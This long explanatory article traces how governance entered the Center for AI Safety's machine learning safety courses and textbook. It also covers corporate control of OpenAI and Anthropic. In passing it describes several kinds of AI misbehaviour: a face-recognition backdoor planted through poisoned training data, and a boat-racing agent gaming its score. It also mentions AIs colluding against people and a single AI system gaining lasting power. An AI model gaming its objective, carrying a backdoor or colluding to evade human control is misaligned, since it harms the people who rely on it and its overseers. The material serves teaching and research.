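# Governance chapters in machine learning safety courses

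## The four-pillar agenda and the first course built on it

Machine learning safety is the study of how AI systems that learn from data can fail and how to make those failures rarer and less harmful. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, released a university-style course called Introduction to ML Safety. The course taught technical research and had no unit on governance, but Hendrycks's 2024 textbook has a chapter on it.

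Governance here means the rules, norms and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, including statutes, company charters and voluntary industry standards. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Compute is the computing power developers use to train and run their models, and the chips that supply it.

### The four pillars

The course took its plan from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda written at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. The agenda divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It defined ML safety research as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. This definition covers only work that is itself machine learning research.

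Robustness research aims to build models that withstand attacks and unusual situations. A self-driving car, for example, will meet stop signs that lean, sit behind branches or appear on LED panels, and it must ignore a stop sign on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and a single mistake can kill. Petabytes of driving data had not solved the problem by 2021, so Hendrycks and colleagues proposed tests that simulate rare events, including ones that people find hard.

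Researchers who work on monitoring look for hazards in models, including ones hidden on purpose. For example, an attacker could slip a few doctored images into the training data for a face-recognition system at a building's entrance, and the system could learn to admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. It would behave normally with everybody else, so ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw, which researchers call a backdoor or trojan. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a contest in which some researchers plant backdoors and others try to find them.

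Alignment research is about what a model pursues. Designers can rarely write down what they want, so they give the model a measurable substitute. The model may then raise the measure without doing what they wanted, which is usually called proxy gaming. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent that had learned by trial and error got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and it never finished the race.

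The fourth pillar, systemic safety, concerns the setting in which people use AI. Even a well-behaved model is dangerous if thieves can steal it or if the officials who control it panic. One research problem is to build models that find security holes in ordinary software and patch them. As in the other pillars, researchers train a model and measure how well it does.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tied the four together with a formula from risk analysis:

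Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, and the formula isn't meant for calculation. A chemical plant can switch to a milder chemical (less hazard), move away from the town (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, alignment reduces the hazard from the model itself, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety can act on all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika also gave a longer version that divides the result by the ability to cope. If people lost control of a very powerful system, that ability might be zero, making the risk unlimited. They used this to distinguish existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, from other risks.

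### The course

TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022), writing under their forum names, presented the course on 6 August in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, after Hendrycks had worked on it for eight months. They wanted it to be the default starting point for machine learning researchers curious about safety and for undergraduates hoping to begin research. The best-known course until then, Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals, gave a conceptual overview. Nobody had yet made a course on experimental safety research with the usual university lectures, readings and assignments. Most existing material also assumed a reader already open to the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and they did not think a working machine learning researcher would be.

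*Introduction to ML Safety*, the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) description of the course in its code repository, calls a solid background in machine learning and deep learning "necessary". Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and nearly all the systems at issue work this way. CAIS recommended that anyone without that background first work through six weeks of an MIT course in machine learning and then part of a university course in deep learning.

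By early 2023 the course's *Schedule* had 23 numbered lectures in seven units:

| Unit | Lectures | Coding assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; Deep Learning Review (optional) | Deep learning |
| Safety Engineering | Risk Decomposition; Accident Models; Black Swans | None |
| Robustness | Adversarial Robustness; Black Swan Robustness | Adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Anomaly Detection; Interpretable Uncertainty; Transparency; Trojans; Detecting Emergent Behavior | Anomaly detection; trojans |
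| Alignment | Honest Models; Power Aversion; Machine Ethics | Machine ethics |
| Systemic Safety | ML for Improved Decision-Making; ML for Cyberdefense; Cooperative AI | None |
| Additional Existential Risk Discussion | X-Risk Overview; Possible Existential Hazards; Safety-Capabilities Balance; Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans; Review and Conclusion | None |

CAIS later renamed the Alignment unit "Control".

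The safety engineering unit drew on industries with a longer record of accidents. Students learned the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. They also studied critics of the model, who hold that failures in complex systems seldom follow a single chain of events from one root cause. The course then went through the pillars in order, with hands-on work. In the robustness unit, students programmed attacks and defences. A standard attack makes many small changes to an image, each chosen to increase the model's error, while keeping the total change below a fixed limit. A standard defence trains the model on the altered images. For the machine ethics assignment, students looked for inconsistencies in language models trained on moral judgements.

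CAIS tested the material that summer in ML Safety Scholars, a paid online programme that put five weeks of machine learning and deep learning before the safety course. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Almost half of the graduates had spent more than 30 hours a week on the programme. The deep learning took so long that students spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. Of the graduates, 44 said the programme had made AI safety seem more important to them, and one said the opposite. But these answers come only from graduates, 90% of whom already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the course could win over the unpersuaded researchers it was meant for.

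A shorter version followed in the autumn. Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* described an eight-week course, from 26 September to 18 November, that would take at least five hours a week. Each week included about an hour of recorded lectures, one to two hours of reading, one to two hours of written work, and an hour of discussion. Another run in spring 2023 had the same weekly load. Its notice, *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, was aimed at people with machine learning backgrounds who wanted careers in empirical safety research, not at future officials, lawyers or company directors.

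### How close it came to policy

The systemic safety unit came closest to covering governance. Its lecture on decision-making began from the worry that leaders make their worst mistakes in a crisis, when they have little time and little foresight. It proposed helping them with forecasting models, which use large amounts of news and data to assign probabilities to political or military events. Researchers score these models on how often they are right and how well their confidence matches their record. They can test the models on past events if they restrict the input to what people knew beforehand. The cyberdefence lecture covered automated patching and the detection of intruders and malicious programs.

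The third lecture, on cooperative AI, used game theory, including the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but each can be sure of a hare by hunting alone. If either doubts the other, both may settle for hares. The course applied the game to AI systems and the risk that several of them, each safe enough alone, might end up in a catastrophic conflict. The same game could also help explain why countries struggle to agree on arms control.

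All three lectures are about things researchers build that institutions may choose to use. A better forecast could help a minister write a sensible law, but it does not oblige companies that train frontier models to do anything. No lecture on the schedule covered regulation, company structure, treaties or controls on chips. The closest entry outside the systemic safety unit is Power Aversion, which lists "governmental formalizations of power bases" among its topics. That lecture was about measuring and limiting the power an AI system acquires, and in early 2023 it had slides but no recording.

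The reading did mention policy, but only in single sentences. The companion text was *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who ran the summer programme. They wrote that tracking and regulating the flow of GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models, could make it less likely that one AI system would overpower all the others. They thought better forecasts might lead to better regulations. In listing objections to building AI that avoids seeking power, they asked what military would want such AI without international coordination. Each of these points could open a lecture on governance, but the text makes them only in passing, while arguing for particular pieces of technical research.

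The summer students had to read that section in their last week. The discussion questions in the programme's curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, covered whether cooperating AI systems would collude against people, how forecasting tools might backfire, and whether cybersecurity would get enough attention anyway. An earlier week came closer to the politics of compute, with a question about which companies and universities will do the research if computing power keeps growing in importance. The curriculum did not follow this with a question about what a government might do about it.

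TW123 and his co-authors explained that they had left out research areas that "don't (yet) have an empirical ML component" because these were not really in scope. The 2021 agenda had the same limit. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy and governance work "integral to safe deployment" but kept to experimental machine learning because they expected most of their readers to be technical. They wrote that tools for auditing AI companies might one day belong to systemic safety if such tools helped regulators. They strongly supported AI policy as a field but set it aside "for purposes of scope".

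They also expected little from regulation. Companies compete to cut costs and to be first. In their example, Boeing took unsafe shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors and put pressure on inspectors, and two crashes killed 346 people. They wrote that strong safety rules almost always come after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can delay even those. They thought early research would help by making safety cheaper, so that companies had less reason to skimp on it, and by giving regulators ready-made solutions, so that they could set higher standards with less intrusion. Hendrycks and Mazeika later applied this idea to anomaly detectors, which flag inputs or behaviour unlike anything a model has encountered before. The two suggested that in some future crisis the detectors might be simple and reliable enough to write into regulation.

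This is a reasonable argument for doing the research early but a weaker one for leaving governance out of the teaching, since a cheap safety feature protects people only if a company chooses to install it or is forced to. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of who would force companies to do this, and the course included none.

The empirical test did not apply to everything on the schedule. Accident models come from engineering and management, and the overview of existential risk consists of arguments, yet both got lectures, the first as background and the second as wider context. A lecture on how aviation regulators approve an aircraft would have fit well with the one on accident models. The stated rule therefore explains why governance was not among the research areas, but does not fully explain why it had no lecture. The intended audience probably explains the rest. The course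 was for people who trained neural networks, and Hendrycks wanted to give them problems they could start on.

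## How a governance chapter entered the course

### Policy suggestions in the 2023 overview

In June 2023 three CAIS researchers published an introduction to AI risk for a much wider audience. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, explained in a footnote that they mostly wrote for empirical AI researchers and had simplified this paper because they thought the topic mattered to everyone. They also divided the subject differently. The four pillars are kinds of research, while the overview's four categories are causes of disaster:

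- Malicious use: people deliberately do harm with AI, for example by making a biological weapon.
- AI race: competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe AI or to hand over control to it.
- Organisational risks: the companies and laboratories that build AI have accidents, leaks or thefts.
- Rogue AIs: AI systems pursue goals against human interests, and people cannot control them.

This division by cause left room for policy, because a cause of disaster may have a remedy other than research. Hendrycks and colleagues made twenty suggestions, most of them a paragraph long, for the first three categories. They considered rogue AI a more technical problem and offered research directions for it.

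To reduce malicious use, they wanted stricter controls on AI systems that can do biological research. They thought developers of the most dangerous models should provide access only through a cloud service that checks who its customers are, and should have to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before releasing it openly. They also wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it would have a reason to buy insurance and its prices would better reflect the risk.

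They proposed slowing the race with safety regulation that holds every company to the same standard, written by regulators who do not depend on large companies for expertise. Companies would have to document their training data, and only a human could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Countries would make agreements, preferably verifiable ones. Governments might eventually have to take direct control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

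The suggestions about organisations were the most detailed. Companies should hire outside "red teams" to look for dangerous behaviour, and should have to make the case that a model will be safe before training it. They should release models in stages, appoint a chief risk officer, and have an internal audit team that reports to the board. At least 30% of their research scientists should work on safety.

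Only two of the twenty, detectors for unusual behaviour and AI for cyberdefence, are research programmes from the 2022 course. The attitude to regulation had changed too. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors had observed that strong safety rules almost always come after a catastrophe, and had put their hopes in early research. The 2023 paper used a similar observation, the old saying that aviation rules are "written in blood", to argue for regulating AI before the first disaster.

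### From the overview to the textbook

A year later, Hendrycks reprinted the overview as chapter 1 of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook that appeared online in 2024 and has a print edition dated 2025. He cut the suggestions for the first three risks, although he still tells readers on page 14 to expect some on the AI race. Later chapters cover many of the same topics at greater length. The governance chapter has headings for liability, public ownership and information security, and the safety engineering chapter has one for safe design principles.

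In the introduction, Hendrycks matches each risk to a later chapter: malicious use to Governance, the AI race to Collective Action Problems, organisational risks to Safety Engineering, and rogue AIs to Single-Agent Safety. He acknowledges that the mapping is loose and imperfect. The governance chapter also contains most of the overview's proposals against the race, such as regulation, international agreements and public control, along with the chief risk officer and internal auditors proposed for organisational risks. It therefore deals with three of the four risks.

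According to the contents page, governance runs from page 446 to page 494, about a tenth of the book. Systemic safety, which was a whole unit of the 2022 course, gets about two pages (169 to 171) in the chapter on single-agent safety, where monitoring, robustness and alignment get between 15 and 19 pages each. Other subjects also grew. The longest chapter, at 84 pages, is on collective action problems and covers game theory, bargaining and evolution. The 2022 course had one lecture on cooperative AI and another on natural selection.

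Hendrycks also rearranged the governance chapter. The contents list beside *Conclusion*, its last page online, shows the chapter's order in May 2024. In a later copy of that page, the list matches the print edition.

| Part of chapter 8 | Pages in print (approx.) | Number online, May 2024 | Number in print and later online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Timelines | None | 8.2 | No longer in the chapter |
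| Economic growth | 5 | No heading of its own | 8.2 |
| Distribution of AI | 11 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Corporate governance | 4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| National governance | 8 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| International governance | 9 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Compute governance | 6 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Conclusion and reading | 3 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In May 2024 the governance chapter began with timelines and covered compute before the other ways to govern AI. The later order begins with growth and puts compute last, and chapter 2 has a new section called Speed of AI Development. CAIS's launch notice, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), lists the rate at which AI systems evolve among the variables in the governance chapter. The print introduction no longer lists it, although both copies of the online conclusion still mention the speed of AI development.

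About 27 pages cover the four levers of governance (companies, national governments, international agreements and compute), but only four of those pages are about companies. Hendrycks's online reading list for the chapter is similarly uneven. Of its seven works, three are about chips and computing power, two about international governance, one about regulating frontier models and one about economic growth, but none about how to run an AI company.

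### Actors and tools

Hendrycks uses the example of medicine to show that governance is more than what governments do. Norms of patient care, professional ethics and licensing bodies all discourage doctors from harming patients for profit.

He names companies, nonprofits, national governments, international organisations and individuals as the actors. He describes individuals both as people harmed by AI and as people who can act against those harms by voting or refusing to buy a product. He groups the European Union with the United Nations as organisations that set policies for countries to carry out. The EU fits this description awkwardly because its regulations can bind companies directly.

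He then sorts the tools of governance into four kinds:

- Information: training researchers and policymakers, sharing data, and publishing analyses of risks and policies.
- Financial incentives: funding, taxes, fees and the prospect of penalties.
- Standards and regulations: a range from informal industry norms to laws that carry penalties.
- Rights: civil liberties such as privacy, and ownership of data, trained models and compute, which people can defend in court.

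The four kinds overlap. A fine for breaking a safety rule, for instance, is both a regulation and a financial incentive. Hendrycks organises the rest of the chapter by who is acting instead, from companies up to groups of countries, and then turns to compute.

### Would growth be explosive?

Before he discusses any of the levers, Hendrycks spends about 16 pages on what AI might do to the economy and who would benefit. He starts with "explosive growth", meaning growth much faster than any in history.

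The case for it rests on semi-endogenous growth theory, which explains growth mainly by population. More people have more ideas, some of those ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. This loop accelerated growth for thousands of years. The theory holds that growth stopped accelerating in the mid-20th century because birth rates fell, so richer societies no longer produced ever more workers and inventors.

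AI could restart the loop because AI workers are software, so their number can grow as fast as companies can make hardware to run them. They might also improve their own designs. Hendrycks points out that the human brain has grown about fourfold since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. The largest machine learning models grew by the same factor roughly every 16 months in the decade after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

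Some studies suggest that AI could make the world economy grow at more than ten times its present rate. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At ten times that rate, 30% a year, it would double in under three years. For most of the time since farming began, output grew by about 0.1% a year and took around 700 years to double.

Hendrycks gives several reasons why this might not happen:

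- Land and the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun are limited.
- Researchers may already have found the easiest ideas, so that each further advance takes more work.
- Industries can be slow to adopt a technology. The first electric dynamo fit for industry dates from the 1870s, but electricity did not greatly boost the US economy until the early 20th century.
- Laws may reserve some medical or legal work for people, and customers may prefer human carers, teachers and musicians.
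- Some tasks may resist automation, especially physical ones, and hold back everything that depends on them.

He adds an effect that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When technology makes workers in one industry more productive, their wages rise. Other industries then have to raise pay to keep their own workers, even if those workers produce no more than before. Their prices rise, and they take up a growing share of the economy. This is one explanation for why televisions have become cheaper while healthcare and education have become more expensive. If AI automates most industries but not all, the rest could come to dominate spending and limit overall growth.

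The limits on land and sunlight are the weakest of these objections. Hendrycks notes that the economy has not reached them, so they rule out endless growth but not a burst lasting some years. The argument from unautomated tasks is stronger, since a few such tasks are enough to hold back growth. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of the work on a product instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace. Output per hour could then rise at most tenfold, however good the AI became. Explosive growth would need robots or some other way to do that last tenth.

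Hendrycks calls the question open. In his pages on growth, he doesn't ask what a government should do differently if the fast scenario is right, which is a strange omission in a chapter on governance. He comes closest a few pages later, when he discusses the "pacing problem", which is that technology can change faster than policymakers can devise rules for it. Explosive growth would make that problem much worse.

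### Who benefits, and who gets access

The pages on distribution begin with jobs. About 5 million people in the United States drive for a living and another 12 million work in manufacturing, and Hendrycks thinks self-driving cars and better robots could threaten both groups. Earlier waves of automation destroyed some jobs and created others, and he accepts that AI may do the same in the near term. Human-level AI would be different, because by his definition it could do every task a person can do, at least as cheaply. That includes any new jobs, so retraining would be pointless. He also describes a model in which wages rise for a long time as automation spreads, then collapse once machines can fully replace labour. Governments might then have to redistribute wealth from the owners of AI to everyone else.

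Hendrycks next considers who should be able to use the most powerful models, and describes three levels of access. Only a small group, such as a company's staff or people with security clearances, can use a restricted model. Anyone can run an open model and change it as they like. Hendrycks calls these models open-source, but many people now say open-weight, because developers often release only the trained parameters, or weights. Structured access is a compromise in which the public can use the model, but the developer keeps it on its own computers, checks who the users are and limits what they can do. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020, letting approved users send requests to the model but not download it.

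If a few officials or executives control the best AI, they could use it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and fix their own values in place for a very long time. Hendrycks calls this top-down misuse. If everybody has the best AI, one person may be enough to start a catastrophe, which he calls bottom-up misuse. Open release also can't be undone, and defenders may not be able to keep up even with the same models, since releasing a deadly pathogen may be much easier than developing and distributing a vaccine. Restricting a model only works if security is good, because thieves can steal the model and release it openly.

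Hendrycks acknowledges that secrecy goes against the habits of academic research, but he cites nuclear physics as a precedent. In the 1930s physicists published work on the nuclear chain reaction, and Nazi Germany began a weapons programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, then worked in secret. But restrictions reduce users' freedom and privacy and delay useful research. He suggests weighing the number and severity of likely misuses against the number and value of good uses. Rules about how people may use a model are usually better targeted than limits on what it can do. The broader limits may still be right if a capability is especially dangerous, if it is much more suited to harm than to good, or if later controls would not be enough.

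He offers structured access as one possible balance, but it addresses only half of the problem. It makes misuse by the public harder and leaves the developer to decide who uses the model and for what. Guarding against top-down misuse would require some further check on the developer.

Open-weight models have also come close to the best closed ones, which limits what structured access can achieve. A company that restricts a dangerous capability can keep it from the public only until an open model catches up. After that, people can probably download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

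Even a short delay is useful in cybersecurity, because software makers can use the new model to find and fix holes before attackers have it. It would help much less against an engineered virus if defence is as slow as Hendrycks expects. Some of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States could not stop their release by regulating its own companies. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in 2023 that when many groups can release a dangerous technology, the least cautious one may decide for all of them. The small gap is better news for anyone worried about concentrated power. As long as some developers keep publishing strong models, no company or government has a monopoly on them, although running the largest ones takes a lot of expensive hardware.

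The last part of the section is about power among AI systems. Hendrycks contrasts an "AI singleton", a single system with lasting power over all other AIs and all humans, with a world of many comparable systems. A singleton becomes more likely if one organisation has a monopoly on advanced AI, or if one system suddenly improves so fast that it can stop the others from catching up. A singleton would end the race because the organisation in charge would have no rivals, but one fault or one bad owner could then be enough to cause a catastrophe.

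With many AIs, some could watch the others, and people might find allies among them. But competition might favour selfish systems, and military AIs could react to one another so quickly that a false alarm starts a war. The AIs might also collude against people, which Hendrycks thinks is more likely if they are few and similar, can communicate freely, and deal with each other repeatedly. Those conditions are plausible, because many of the AI agents now in use are copies of a handful of models.

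### How CAIS teaches it

The Center for AI Safety first taught the book in an online course from July to October 2024. According to the launch notice, participants would spend nine weeks in small-group discussions, with readings and lecture videos, and then four weeks on a personal project. The course was free, took about five hours a week and, unlike the 2022 course, required no technical background.

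The book's website also has review questions with model answers. In *Distribution*, students name the risks of very open AI and of tightly controlled AI, and the model answer contrasts bottom-up with top-down misuse. In *National Governance*, they explain why legal liability is not enough. The answer is that a disaster could cost more than a company can pay, or could disrupt the legal system itself. In *Corporate Governance*, the model answer is that audits and public reporting create "guarantees" for stakeholders. This is too strong, because auditors can miss things and companies can choose what to report.

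A student who remembers a few sentences of the chapter can answer all of these questions. None of them requires a decision, such as whether a government should let a company release a particular model. The 2022 coding assignments were more demanding because students had to build something that worked. The project at the end of the online course partly makes up for this, since participants can spend four weeks on a policy question.

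CAIS aimed its spring 2023 course at people with machine learning backgrounds, but by late 2025 it was looking for students outside computer science. On 3 October, Edson (2025) sent *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* to the European Political Science Association's mailing list on behalf of CAIS. The email invited academics and professionals in political science and international relations to join the next cohort, and suggested that their expertise could help shape global norms.

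That cohort began on 3 November 2025 with a week on the basics of AI, which applicants with enough machine learning experience could ask to skip. Seven more weeks of teaching followed, each with a 90-minute group session, and the projects ran until 1 February 2026. The course page, *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, has testimonials from a policy professional at the US House of Representatives, a doctoral student in computer science and a lecturer in AI. These are evidence that the course reached at least one person in government, but CAIS chose them, so they don't show how many it reached. The page has no enrolment or completion figures, whereas Woodside published the numbers of graduates and dropouts for the 2022 programme.

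*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an October 2026 issue of CAIS's newsletter, announced a free introductory course on the online course platform Coursera. On the book's website, Hendrycks describes the course as an abridged and updated version of the textbook. Its three modules cover what AI can do today and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance strategies. Governance had no unit in the 2022 course and one of eight chapters in the book, but is now one of three modules. Safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and collective action, which together fill more than half of the textbook, have no modules of their own.

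## Corporate governance of AI companies

Companies are the first of the four levers in Hendrycks's chapter. An AI company decides whether to train a model, how long to test it and when to release it, often before any regulator has seen it. Hendrycks starts with what a company is for, then covers its legal form, owners, board and managers, and finally the checks on all of them. At each level, the practical question is who could stop an unsafe release.

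### Purpose and legal form

Under shareholder theory, a company exists to earn returns for its shareholders, and the main problem of governance is that managers may serve themselves instead. Under stakeholder theory, the company also has responsibilities to employees, business partners and civil society. If a new model could help someone build a weapon, a director who follows shareholder theory would consider the likely lawsuits and lost customers, while one who follows stakeholder theory would also consider the harm to victims. Hendrycks takes the stakeholder view because he wants to know how AI companies can best serve the public.

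Google, Microsoft and Meta are C corporations, the most common American form. Directors of such companies owe duties to shareholders, but Hendrycks overstates these when he writes that the companies must maximise shareholder value. Under the "business judgment rule", courts don't overturn decisions that directors make carefully and without conflicts of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who think boards are wrong to believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. A board that delayed a model for safety reasons would therefore be unlikely to lose a shareholder lawsuit over the delay.

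Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Hendrycks says the directors can do this, but Delaware law requires it. The law also requires them to consider the people the company's conduct affects. This duty is weak, however, because those people cannot sue, and judges defer to the directors when shareholders sue. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides from Hamburg, a company's legal form gives its directors discretion but does not guide how they use it.

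The slides also describe a duty of oversight, which applies to ordinary corporations too. Delaware boards must have a system for monitoring risks that are critical to the business. A board that made no attempt to find out about dangerous test results could be in breach, but one that read the results and approved the release anyway probably would not be.

### Owners, directors and managers

Shareholders elect the board. They can also raise concerns at the annual meeting, vote on resolutions and sue directors. Hendrycks gives the example of an Alphabet shareholder who in 2019 called for a committee on societal risk. None of these powers is quick enough to stop a particular release, and founders can weaken them by selling the public shares with few votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology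 companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

A large investor may have other kinds of influence, or may buy the whole company, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. The textbook incorrectly gives the year as 2016.

The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets priorities and oversees risk. Its influence on a release is usually indirect, because executives run the company from day to day. Hendrycks suggests that a company could write a specific power into its rules, such as a board veto over deploying a new model. Without a veto, a board that disagrees with its chief executive has to persuade them or dismiss them, as OpenAI's board tried to do in 2023. Hendrycks also recommends asking candidates for senior jobs what they think about AI risk, and points out that pay affects how executives behave.

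### OpenAI from the profit cap to the Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It needed much more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit. In this capped-profit structure, which the textbook describes, investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission and no shareholders to answer to, so they had the formal power to refuse any release.

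The new money also gave employees and Microsoft power over OpenAI. Employees held equity, and Microsoft supplied capital and computing. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI and his return. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new laboratory. That same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, all of whom Microsoft had promised jobs, threatened to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them and resigned. The directors still had the legal right to refuse, but refusing would have left the company with almost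 no staff. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode therefore shows that a board with full legal authority could not remove a popular chief executive. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could hold back one dangerous model, which would require much less of the staff. But the employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast for safety.

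In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit sell its controlling shares. Former employees and civil-society groups objected, and in May 2025 the company announced a new plan that it said would keep the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation. The Center for AI Safety was unconvinced, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #54*, which directs readers to the textbook for more on corporate governance, pointed out that the plan would remove the cap on profits. The newsletter also warned that the nonprofit, which had previously overseen development and deployment itself, would have influence only through the directors it appointed.

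OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Although it is a minority owner, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director.

The agreement with California's attorney general also gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is close to the veto that Hendrycks suggested, and it partly addresses CAIS's objection. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee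 can overrule that decision. If the executives resisted, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, who could replace Altman.

The weakness is that nearly every Foundation director is also a director of the company (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that Altman selected the current board. The partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

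### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, added a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the 2023 design, in which the trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three.

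The textbook says that the trust can choose Anthropic's board members, "who could in theory fire the CEO". The trust has had the right to choose four of the seven since February 2026, and it kept that right when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the offering, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
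|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
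| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats if most of them agree. If they can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire.

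The trustees also choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. Even that last step is uncertain, since Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule that a decision about releasing a dangerous model must go to the board.

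The trust's majority is also narrower than it looks. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays TechCrunch's report that one of the four trust directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL's website, Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Without the designated seat, the trust is sure of only three directors, the same number as the founders.

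A trust that can elect most of a company's directors can lose its majority, without losing any of its rights, if it is slow to fill a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post, listed who had elected each director as of 7 October, before the offering. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, so its appointees made up half of the six directors in office. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

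Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the preliminary prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a body for general good governance rather than for AI safety. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may well be good at choosing directors, but they would probably depend on other people's advice to judge whether a model is safe.

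### The amoral drift objection

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice. A bidder plans to adopt the practice and offers shareholders more than their shares are currently worth. Each shareholder may dislike the harm, but one small holding hardly affects the outcome, so most feel no responsibility and sell. Boards that foresee such a bid adopt the harmful practice themselves to keep control.

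Anthropic's structure is a good defence against a takeover. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still have less than half of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors. Once the founders' share has lapsed, Anthropic will also stagger the directors' terms so that only about a third of the seats come up for election each year.

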